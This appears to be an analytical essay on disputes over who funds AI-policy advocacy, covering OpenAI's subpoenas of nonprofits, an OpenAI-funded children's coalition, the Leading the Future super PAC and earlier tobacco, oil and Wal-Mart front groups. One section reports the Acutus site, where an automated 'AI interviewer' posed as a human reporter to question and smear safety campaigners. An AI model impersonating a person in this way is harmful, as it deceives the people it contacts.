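Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a short reply to Sacks. He said that AI poses very serious risks, and that some wealthy people agreeing "isn't an argument against it". He is right about that, because whether advanced AI is dangerous doesn't depend on who paid for the research. A critic who thinks the danger is small has to argue about AI.

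Most people can't judge the danger themselves, though, and have to rely on what others tell them. Adelstein also relied on others' views when he said that even AI developers see a few-percent chance of human extinction. When an argument depends on who believes something, it matters whether those people are paid to say it and whether they reached the view independently. A donor's money can't make a claim false, but it can affect how much to trust a speaker, how many voices are independent, and whom a group represents.

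The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply on trust in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He was answering people who think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. His best evidence is that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger years before he founded the company, so he can hardly have invented it to help the company. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said in a podcast interview that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

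Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This rebuts the crudest form of the charge that safety warnings serve AI companies, which is that executives made up the danger. It doesn't rebut the subtler form, that an executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer whichever rules his own company can best afford. Sincerity also doesn't answer the complaint about Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, since even a perfectly honest judge should step aside from a case involving a company she owns shares in.

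Some hostile critics accept that the fear is real. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026) writes that Coxon's "doomerism seems heartfelt". Goertzel complains that Coxon belonged to an organised network of people worried about AI before joining OpenAI or Anthropic, and timed his resignation with its support. Coxon left two months before his equity vested, so resigning cost him money whether or not the network supported him.

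If Goertzel has the history right, the resignation is still weaker evidence about what goes on inside the company. An engineer who arrives unworried and leaves alarmed has probably seen something alarming, but one who was already worried may have seen nothing new. That working there didn't reassure him is still some evidence. Amodei's early warnings have the same drawback, because they came before Anthropic's commercial interests but also before anything he learned by running the company.

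### How many independent voices there are

Alexander was defending AI safety against the charge that it was a corporate plot. Wang, writing two weeks later, accused a network of donors and acquaintances, and some of Alexander's evidence supports that accusation. Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who both later worked at Open Philanthropy, took part in the 2013 debate about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's strategy. The 2017 podcast came from 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers organisation. The adviser Amodei hired that year was Page Hedley, whose group Guidelight supported the 2026 open letter on slowing AI.

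At OpenAI, Hedley had suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body, so he evidently wanted coordination before the 2026 grant. But people who now appear in separate organisations have also known and agreed with one another for years.

When four sources with the same donor tell a congressional aide that they support an AI rule, their agreement is stronger evidence if they judged the rule separately than if they adopted the donor's judgement. Suppose the aide starts out thinking the rule is as likely to be needed as not, and each source is twice as likely to support it if it is needed than if it is not. If the four judged separately, their agreement multiplies the odds that the rule is needed by 2⁴, or 16, and the aide should be about 94 per cent confident. If all four adopted the donor's judgement, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 2, and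 the aide should be about 67 per cent confident.

Defenders may reply that the four experts held their view before anyone paid them. That supports their sincerity, but their agreement still counts for less than it would if they had been chosen without regard to their views. A funder looking for experts with a certain view can find four whether 5 per cent of experts hold it or 90 per cent.

The best evidence therefore comes from people the funder didn't pick. This is why Alexander leads with a survey of AI researchers and emphasises Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI who began warning about it in 2023. Bengio's nonprofit LawZero has since taken money from Open Philanthropy, but his reputation and warnings predate that funding.

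Horizon instead argues that its fellows don't promote a single position. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, it said that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host offices direct the fellows' work. It has placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* explains that Horizon's founders also wanted to supply expertise that policymakers lacked, having already struggled with social media and the gig economy.

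The balance between parties is a good answer to the claim that Open Philanthropy tells the fellows what to say. But it doesn't show a balance of opinion about AI, and a donor can have a stake in an issue without giving anyone orders.

Horizon also told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. This is hard to check because, besides the money from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Horizon has received millions through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from many wealthy people. Horizon's share could have come from dozens of independent donors or very few.

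Defenders concede much about the concentration of funding. In the statement that Roytburg printed, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson defended the organisation's belief in technology but did not dispute Weiss-Blatt's description of the organisation as "by far" the largest donor. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) defends people who warn about AI but grants that many of the groups involved are well funded and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

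Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both came from CSET, whose founder, Jason Matheny, later sat on Horizon's advisory board. In a field this young, the same people were bound to keep turning up, which is a fair explanation for the overlap in staff but doesn't make their opinions independent.

### Whom the groups represent

A sincere group with a true message may still represent only its staff and donors. McCarthy and Zald noted that an organisation made up only of conscience constituents has trouble claiming to speak for the people it means to help. AI safety groups could answer that everybody would benefit from avoiding extinction, but people can benefit from a campaign they disagree with. In McCarthy and Zald's example, a woman who opposed the women's movement might still gain from the jobs it opened up.

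Adelstein also told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and job loss, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". This is a good reply to Sacks, because the donors can't easily have manufactured fears they weren't promoting. But if Adelstein is right, the defence is harder to make, because a group that campaigns on extinction can't count everyone who worries about AI as a supporter.

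Many other lobbies are unrepresentative too. The American Prospect (1992) quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's complaint that in the world of pressure groups "the chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". Nownes and Neeley (1996), in *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation*, found that public interest groups were most likely to form around issues that interest well-educated, affluent white people. AI safety groups may be no less representative than the average Washington lobby, but the average lobby is not very representative. Representativeness matters little for a think tank that offers only its research, and much more for a group that claims to speak for the public.

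Open Philanthropy's spokesperson also told Roytburg that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of AI's risks. Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre groups working on catastrophic risks from AI, but that years of searching had turned up only a few that seemed good enough to fund. He urged people to start more such groups and apply.

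His offer suggests that the donors don't want only left-wing allies. But a group founded in response to it would exist because a funder wanted it, which is what critics mean by "top-down". Whether it represented anyone would depend on whether conservatives joined for their own reasons, as older Americans did when the unions organised them to campaign for Medicare.

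## The case that industry uses the accusation as a weapon

In September 2026 Johnston argued that the charge of running a bought campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He directs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies and publishes the news site Model Republic. People who share his view claim that AI companies and their allies use questions about funding to burden and discredit critics, and that these companies and allies hide their own part in campaigns against regulation. The second claim has better evidence because hidden sponsorship tends to leave records, while the first depends on motive, which is usually not recorded.

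### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was restructuring its business, which a nonprofit controlled, and its co-founder Elon Musk was suing it for abandoning its original mission. Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, filed a brief supporting Musk's suit, and other groups publicly criticised the restructuring. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits, including the Midas Project.

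OpenAI subpoenaed the groups' communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of its rival Meta, according to Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. OpenAI also wanted Encode's communications about SB 53, a California bill that would make large AI companies report on safety. OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against the bill.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it looked suspicious that several groups had come out against the restructuring after Musk sued. He wrote that this raised "transparency questions about who was funding them". That was a fair question about Encode, which had taken Musk's side in court. OpenAI's request about SB 53 is much harder to defend, since the company could have checked for Musk's funding by asking for a list of donors.

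Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, replied on X that Musk didn't fund the group and had never spoken to it. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk, but OpenAI had asked for the names of every journalist and congressional office his group had talked to about the restructuring. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group that wasn't subpoenaed, told Zeff that much of the AI safety community is quite critical of Musk's AI company. He thought OpenAI meant to silence its critics. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

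Calvin said that Encode objected to handing over its private communications and that OpenAI never replied. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI has not made public any evidence that Musk was behind Encode or the Midas Project. The subpoenas still did harm. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover his group, and many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. A large company can do such harm whether or not its suspicion is correct. Exxon had earlier taken legal action over the Rockefeller family's funding of its critics.

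Kwon's suspicion that Musk or Zuckerberg was behind the safety groups also fits badly with David Sacks's charge the same week, which blamed Anthropic. Weiss-Blatt lists neither Musk nor Zuckerberg among the field's main funders.

### The children's coalition that OpenAI paid for

In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, publicly merged two competing California ballot proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) put out a press release, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) covered the merger the same day. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that the alliance surprised people because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill a few months earlier.

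In a March letter, several other child-safety groups and EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue (EPIC, 2026). By then the measure's backers had put it on hold and turned to the state legislature. A new group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, was asking child-safety organisations to endorse a list of policy priorities.

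The San Francisco Standard then reported that all of the coalition's money came from OpenAI. A Mysterium VPN company blog summarising the Standard's findings adds that three OpenAI lawyers had formed the coalition's political committee on 8 January. The coalition's homepage and membership page did not mention OpenAI, and emails to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act.

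At least two organisations withdrew when they learned of OpenAI's role. In *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, Wilkins quotes one organiser who spoke of "a very grimy feeling". Josh Golin of the children's group Fairplay had refused to join after discovering OpenAI's involvement, because he didn't want the company to write its own rules on children.

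This is the strongest of the 2026 cases. It rests on the committee's origins and on what endorsers say they knew, so nobody has to infer a sponsor from who stood to gain. OpenAI has a partial defence, since anyone who searched for the act would have found the January announcement. But when the coalition asked people for endorsements, it left out the fact they were most likely to care about.

The Standard called the priorities "vague but fairly uncontroversial", as quoted in Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. So the endorsers may have agreed with everything they signed and still been misled about whom they were helping. Intuit's campaign used its allies in much the same way.

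### Leading the Future and its supporters

The other cases involve Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against strict AI regulation. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* reports that the PAC launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and the backing of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Its sister organisation, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to name its donors.

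Build American AI claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used data from Google and Meta to show that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or roughly a dollar per supporter. Some advertisements asked viewers to help America "beat China". Another said that "Congress must act now", which could easily attract people who want more regulation than the group does. Build American AI did not address Transformer's questions about the campaign.

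The people on the list seem to be real, so it would be wrong to call them fake supporters. But they may have only typed their details into a web page, which is little evidence of an independent constituency.

Build American AI also paid for messages that didn't look like its own. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. The agency had pitched the campaign to Lorenz, who covers influencers. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, calls the resulting posts undisclosed advertising in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

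Critics often attribute all this to OpenAI, which says it has given neither group any money or other support. In June it said in a statement that Brockman and his wife donate in a personal capacity, and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". The newsletter Obsolete collects the evidence against OpenAI's account. Brockman gave $25 million and told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set up the super PAC, though he says he isn't involved in running it. Also in June, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, but OpenAI denied this.

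OpenAI's president funds the super PAC and OpenAI's chief lobbyist helped start it, but calling it "OpenAI's super PAC" goes beyond what anyone has proved. Similarly, Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic don't make his grants Anthropic's grants.

### The Acutus news site

In April 2026 Calvin received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen, asking for written answers for an article in The Wire by Acutus. The article already had a title. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who could not find any such reporter. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was software.

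Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months, with no bylines or named editors. A program that detects AI writing classified only three of them as written by humans. Such programs can be wrong, but the site's own code supported the result. The code included a button for generating a story draft, instructions for an "AI interviewer", and records of an automated review that had marked 42 articles as needing revision, all of which the site published.

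Johnston linked Acutus to OpenAI's president in four steps:

- Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and the firm's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. Acutus also quoted Hynes as an expert and ran articles that suited Novus's clients.
- Novus to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Novus named it as a client on its website.
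- Targeted Victory to Leading the Future. The consulting firm's chief executive co-founded the super PAC.
- Leading the Future to Brockman, one of its largest donors.

The last three links are on the public record, but the evidence for the first is circumstantial. Even if all four are real, a list of clients doesn't show what each client bought, and only 14 of the articles, about 15 per cent, covered AI. Johnston prefaced his conclusion with "if I'm right", and Futurism called the evidence "not a smoking gun".

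Leading the Future's reply was stronger evidence of the connection than the investigation itself. The super PAC said of Acutus that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had dropped the vendor, which confirms that a firm working for Leading the Future used the site. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) allows that the denials may be true. Sponsors that work through consultants and subcontractors can stay ignorant of what they are paying for.

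Acutus used accusations as a weapon. After the safety campaigner John Sherman said on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI, the site named the clients of his video production firm and reported that it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that it received its own email from "Michael Chen" in February, about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

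Hardly anyone read the results, and Acutus published nothing new after the exposure. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, warns in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Acutus deceived the people it interviewed, but probably very few others.

### Two accounts on opposite sides

In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston reported that two anonymous X accounts had ties to Build American AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer" posed as one of them. "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling.

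Obsolete notes that the rifle appeared two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property, and that people associated with the super PAC blamed such attacks on this kind of language. If the super PAC's associates ran "John Doomer", they were manufacturing the extremism they condemned. That would be a stranger and nastier form of astroturfing, which normally invents supporters for the sponsor's side.

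The evidence is weaker than for Acutus. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes accounts "tied to people connected to" the super PAC, which is two steps short of saying that the super PAC ran them. It also says that almost all the people amplifying the content were Leading the Future affiliates, including the super PAC's co-leader Josh Vlasto, and names OpenAI's Kwon too. Sharing a post is poor evidence of having written it, but it does show that senior people were willing to spread anonymous abuse of their critics, some of which used pictures of people with Down syndrome as punchlines.

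### Ten thousand posts

Coxon's resignation message drew 173 million views on X in September 2026. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety groups, and he identified dozens of accounts behind them. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". Posts using each one spiked right after the resignation.

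The loudest accounts belonged to an overlapping set of people and organisations: Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, the anti-regulation group Alliance for the Future, the All-In podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and a newer group called Innovation Council Action. Johnston also found that people with no known ties to the industry, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, posted heavily. Some critics were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses warnings about AI as industry hype.

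This analysis shows who was vocal, but it can't show that anybody organised them. Johnston searched for accounts that pushed a message, so finding them isn't evidence of coordination. A warning that so many people saw would provoke a sharp reaction without any planning. Andreessen Horowitz and the White House also posted under their own names, so readers could take their interests into account. Johnston did establish that many people telling the public to follow the money had money or power at stake themselves.

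Politicians listened to Coxon despite the attacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Ted Cruz, who had complained in 2024 about fellows serving their funders, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours.

Innovation Council Action is the most awkward group on the list for Sacks, who accuses billionaires of manufacturing fear of AI. It is another 501(c)(4), launched in March 2026 with a claimed $100 million and Sacks's endorsement. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found a Utah filing that lists three directors, two of them senior executives at Sacks's company, Craft Ventures. That doesn't prove that Sacks controls or funds the group. But its links to him are at least as close as many of the links critics have drawn between safety groups and Moskovitz, whose grantmaker publishes its grants.

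The group's activity was hard to find at first. In June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* could not trace any election spending by the group and found a promotional video with 15 views. A spokesperson replied that earlier reports of the group's spending and structure were accurate.

In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* provided better evidence of payment. It traced shortened links that more than 80 influencers had posted on X. Each link led to an article through a tracking address that recorded which influencer had sent the reader. Many of the final web addresses named Urban Legend, a marketing firm whose contract terms promise influencers a fee for clicks and sign-ups. The investigation found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, and most posts gave no hint of payment.

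The influencers were very probably paid, but it is less clear by whom. One post was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, but that doesn't prove that the group paid for them. Several attacked OpenAI as "woke", so OpenAI's allies are unlikely to have commissioned those, and three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI. Urban Legend, which declined to comment, seems to have had several clients who disagreed with one another.

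That month Model Republic also reported on hundreds of fake accounts that had defended the chipmaker Nvidia and attacked limits on chip exports. *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers over chip* traces them to an Israeli influence operation, but that doesn't establish who hired the operation. An earlier Model Republic article, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, had the same problem. It admitted that the funding "remains unclear" but called the AI industry "the obvious beneficiary". Safety groups object when critics guess at their sponsors by asking who benefits.

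The four questions from the start separate these cases quite sharply:

| | Is the sponsor hidden? | Who decides? | Is there an independent constituency? | Would it survive losing its donor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition | Yes, from the groups it approached | OpenAI, whose lawyers founded it | The endorsers have one, the coalition doesn't | No, though the endorsers would |
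| Build American AI | Partly: one donor is known | Staff close to Leading the Future | Real names, doubtful commitment | Probably not |
| Acutus | Yes | Apparently Novus | No | No sign that it could |
| The two X accounts | Yes | Unproven | None known | Perhaps, as they cost little to run |
| Innovation Council Action | Yes | Three directors, two from Sacks's firm | None visible | Unknown |
| Critics on X in September | Mostly no | Each account's owner | Yes, in part | Many would carry on |

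### The investigators' own funders

Nearly everyone who exposed these campaigns has a stake in the dispute. OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston's group, and he says an anonymous account from the same political network targeted him personally. Tallinn's fund supports Encode, which gave him the Acutus email. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center, which takes money from Coefficient Giving. One reader of the Acutus article praised the work, then asked Model Republic to disclose its funding sources.

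The answer to that question wouldn't change Acutus's code, which any visitor could inspect, or the names in the Utah filing. An investigator's own interests matter more when the claim is that an anonymous account has "ties" to somebody, because readers have to take more of it on trust.

Safety groups also present themselves in flattering ways. Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation, describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech". When Transformer checked, its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion, which had given it $20 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI, a British safety group, has worked with YouTube creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, thinks the contest between the rival super PACs looks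 like a "tug-of-war between competitors". She has a point about the super PACs, but her description doesn't fit volunteers who want both companies to stop.

The industry's campaigns don't seem to have achieved much. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored AI regulation, gained support in his race for Congress after Leading the Future attacked him. By October the super PAC was reporting a quarter with no new donations, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the pro-safety PACs as a major funding force.

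A company that hides its lobbying can still be right that one couple pays for most of its opponents. Acutus and the children's coalition therefore don't refute the accusation against the safety groups, though the groups' defenders sometimes cite them as if they did.

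## Front groups of the tobacco, oil and retail industries

Accusations about AI lobbying rest partly on inference because outsiders seldom see a sponsor's private files, but the tobacco industry's files are public. Settlements with 46 American states led the major cigarette companies to release more than 40 million pages of internal documents, including plans bought from public relations firms. Wal-Mart never had to release its files this way, but reporters and the company's own contractors revealed much of the same kind of information.

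### The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition

In December 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a report on the harm done by secondhand smoke. Two months later Ellen Merlo, a senior vice president of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, wrote to the company's chief executive that "our overriding objective is to discredit the EPA report". She also wanted to stop states, cities and businesses from banning smoking. Merlo had hired the public relations firm APCO, which warned that industry spokespeople are "not always credible or appropriate messengers". Both quotations appear in DeSmog's *The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC)*, a profile of the group that APCO later built.

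TASSC began its public campaign in late 1993, with Garrey Carruthers, a former governor of New Mexico, as chairman. It described itself as a "grassroots-based" watchdog that wanted governments to use sound science.

Philip Morris needed other industries partly as cover. APCO's staff wanted to "link the tobacco issue with other more 'politically correct' products", as Rampton and Stauber report in *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"*. A complaint about secondhand smoke research would look like one of many if it appeared alongside complaints about asbestos, dioxin and radon. Philip Morris also doubted that it could discredit the EPA over tobacco alone, and hoped to turn "all of the EPA's enemies against it at one time". Chemical and oil companies had reason to join because they had their own disputes with the agency. Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "sound science" and "good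 epidemiology"*, likewise conclude from the internal documents that the company recruited other industries to obscure its role.

APCO also looked for outside money to help hide that Philip Morris was the main funder. DeSmog lists 15 funders, including Exxon, General Motors and 3M. Philip Morris budgeted $880,000 for TASSC in 1994. If each of the other 14 had paid $10,000, the price of a seat on the steering committee in 1995, Philip Morris would have supplied 86 per cent of the money. The effective number of funders would have been about 1.3, compared with the 15 listed.

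In its *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)*, the public relations firm APCO advised Philip Morris to begin the launch of The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC) outside Washington and New York because it expected fewer "cynical reporters" elsewhere. APCO offered a tour of six cities for $74,700, and its first criterion for choosing them was whether they were in states that Philip Morris was targeting in 1994. One of the plan's stated goals was to prepare a grassroots campaign "to assist Philip Morris with its issues".

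John Boltz, who managed media affairs at Philip Morris, supplied a list of sympathetic reporters, but APCO set up the interviews. His colleague Jack Lenzi explained that they "thought it best to remove any possible link to PM". Philip Morris planned to refer reporters who called about TASSC to the coalition's telephone line, which an APCO employee answered.

Philip Morris was willing to admit that it gave TASSC money, but it drafted a denial for anyone who asked whether it had created TASSC as a front group. The reply said "No, not at all" and added that Philip Morris had contributed to TASSC as it had to various other groups. The denial was a lie, and the true statement about a donation made it more believable. The budget set aside $5,000 a month for Carruthers. When a Denver radio station asked who was paying, he answered that "we don't want to be caught being a crusader for a single industry".

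These papers are strong evidence of astroturfing because the sponsor and its agents wrote them for one another. They are weaker evidence that TASSC changed anyone's mind, since APCO was trying to sell its services.

### Get Government Off Our Back

R.J. Reynolds, a cigarette company, built a front group from organisations that mostly believed what they were saying. Its public relations firm proposed the coalition, called Get Government Off Our Back, in October 1994, when federal agencies were considering rules on tobacco and on smoking at work. The first 11 members came largely from the tobacco trade in North Carolina. A few months later the coalition published a list of 39 mostly national groups, few of which had an obvious link to tobacco.

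Apollonio and Bero (2007), in *Industry Front Groups*, found that the tobacco industry had funded at least 18 of the coalition's 39 member organisations, among them Citizens for a Sound Economy, which belonged to the Koch network. Other organisations asked to join without being invited. Many of these groups already opposed regulation, so their support was real. The coalition was still a front group, because R.J. Reynolds had created it and never publicly admitted sponsoring it.

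In 1994, one of the country's largest cigarette companies was paying for a campaign whose organisers said they were protecting small businesses. They argued that larger firms "often welcome new regulations" that wipe out their competitors. Opponents of AI safety groups now make the same argument, which can be correct.

Apollonio and Bero credit the coalition with helping to derail two sets of tobacco rules, but they concede that industry documents leave its influence uncertain. R.J. Reynolds's papers stop mentioning the coalition by the start of 1996, and the workplace safety agency did not withdraw its smoking rule until December 2001. Other causes could have contributed to the withdrawal during those almost six years.

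### The National Smokers Alliance

Philip Morris also wanted ordinary smokers to speak up, so in 1993 it used another public relations firm, Burson-Marsteller, to create the National Smokers Alliance. The alliance's president was a vice president of the firm. According to Tobacco Tactics, a website that documents the industry's methods, the alliance paid hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed students, to sign up members in bars and bowling alleys. The alliance reported this in its own newsletter. It also used telemarketers, a toll-free number, full-page newspaper ads and a mailing to hundreds of thousands of smokers, but kept the names of its corporate funders off its materials.

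A signature collected in a bar by a paid recruiter is about as much evidence of commitment as a name that Build American AI gathered with online advertisements. But the members were real people, and some had real complaints. In early 1998, a month after California banned smoking in bars, owners across the state were protesting that they had lost business. *Behind Fuming Bar Owners Is Savvy, Well-Heeled Group*, a newspaper report carried by the Media Awareness Project, found that their complaints were genuine but that the alliance was running much of the campaign with help from Burson-Marsteller.

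The members' interests conflicted with the sponsor's over quitting. Polls showed that 70 per cent of adult smokers wanted to quit. The alliance's stated mission to "empower" smokers worried tobacco strategists, one of whom wrote that "we don't want to 'empower' them to the point that they'll quit". An independent smokers' organisation might well have helped its members quit.

Burson-Marsteller also suggested ways to use the alliance, which SourceWatch describes in *Additional Items for Discussion*. They included taking customers away from Taco Bell, a restaurant chain that had gone smoke-free, and asking members to help pay for Philip Morris's lawsuits. These ideas came from a brainstorming session and the alliance may never have acted on them, but the firm clearly saw the membership as something its client could use.

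*Consent and counter-mobilization*, a 2007 history of the National Smokers Alliance, judges that the group succeeded in only some of its campaigns. The alliance's board voted to dissolve it in January 2001. In its closing statement, the alliance named Philip Morris, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard as funders and claimed more than 3 million members (National Smokers Alliance, 2001). It said it still had money, but that continuing would require "a massive diversion of energy and resources to fundraising". One dollar a year from each member would have raised $3 million, so either the membership figure meant very little or hardly any members cared enough to pay.

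### Working Families for Wal-Mart

In 2005 American unions started two campaigns against Wal-Mart over its treatment of workers. Wal-Mart hired the public relations firm Edelman, which organised the group Working Families for Wal-Mart that December so that people outside the company could answer its critics. Hudson (2006) reports in *A Look Behind the Wal-Mart PR Machine* that Wal-Mart provided the money and Edelman the staff.

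When the group launched, news agencies reported that Wal-Mart was its largest backer, according to HuffPost's *Wal-Mart Astroturf Campaign Employs Former Bush 'Attack Dogs'*. A company spokeswoman said that Wal-Mart "partly funded" the group, which was probably an understatement, since a member of its steering committee later said she knew of no other funding. The group would not say how much Wal-Mart gave.

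In the spring of 2006, temporary workers sat at tables outside Wal-Mart stores around Atlanta, inviting shoppers to join Working Families for Wal-Mart and offering them the chance to win a party. The workers did not tell shoppers who was paying, according to a news report quoted in SourceWatch's *Working Families for Wal-Mart*. The card shoppers filled in mentioned only lower prices and more jobs. Wal-Mart also helped send a recruitment letter to thousands of its suppliers, who had an obvious reason not to offend the company. After a year the group claimed 150,000 supporters.

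The worst embarrassment was "Wal-Marting Across America", a travel blog by a couple who drove a motorhome between Wal-Mart car parks and wrote cheerfully about the people they met. In October 2006 BusinessWeek revealed that the couple had financial backing from Wal-Mart's side. Working Families for Wal-Mart had paid for the trip, and one of the bloggers was the sister of an executive at Edelman, Wal-Mart's PR firm. The other was a Washington Post photographer who agreed to repay $2,200, PR Watch reported in *Front Group's Fake Blog Just One of Wal-Mart's Recent Woes*. Edelman's chief executive, Richard Edelman, apologised for "failing to be transparent", according to CNNMoney's *Wal-Mart PR firm pulls fake blog stunt, and runs for cover* (2006).

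A week later Edelman added its employees' names to two more blogs that had looked independent, as MediaPost reported in *Edelman Reveals Two More Wal-Mart 'Flogs'*. People paid to defend Wal-Mart wrote one of them, Paid Critics, to expose the company's opponents as tools of the unions.

The group's chairman, the civil rights leader Andrew Young, had already resigned in August after making derogatory remarks about Jewish, Korean and Arab shopkeepers. Neither scandal ended the group immediately, and it was still operating that December. But it had little independent support. Its money came from Wal-Mart, its staff worked for Wal-Mart's publicists, and many of its supporters had only filled in a card. It was useful to Wal-Mart as long as people thought the company's defenders were independent, and after October few journalists would have assumed that. The union campaigns also had powerful sponsors,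 but these were publicly known, so Edelman's bloggers had little to expose.

### Oil companies and a coalition with known members

In *The denial industry*, Monbiot (2006) traces the corporate funding of climate denial back to Philip Morris and APCO. TASSC is a direct link between the tobacco and oil industries, since ExxonMobil gave at least $80,000 to the coalition and its successor from 1998 onwards. In April 1998 Steven Milloy, who ran TASSC, helped draft a plan for a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. The team wrote that it would achieve victory when "average citizens 'understand' (recognize) uncertainties in climate science".

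Monbiot's count of 124 organisations is less convincing because it includes both groups that took ExxonMobil's money and groups that merely "work closely" with those that did. Critics who map AI safety groups by their connections have the same problem.

The National Wetlands Coalition, founded in 1989, opposed federal protection of wetlands as too broad, although its name suggested a conservation charity. By 1995 it had about 60 members, including Exxon, Texaco, utilities and municipal associations. Its corporate members were known and had a shared interest of their own, so it was closer to a trade association with a misleading name, though people often cite it as a classic case of astroturfing. Researchers later used it in an experiment on front groups.

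### What proved the charge

Apollonio and Bero sensibly recommend investigating who funds newly formed coalitions. But so many genuine groups have a patron that finding one does very little to prove a group is a front. In these cases, investigators also found out what the sponsor did and what it told people.

| Evidence | TASSC | National Smokers Alliance | Working Families for Wal-Mart | A donor's openly listed grants |
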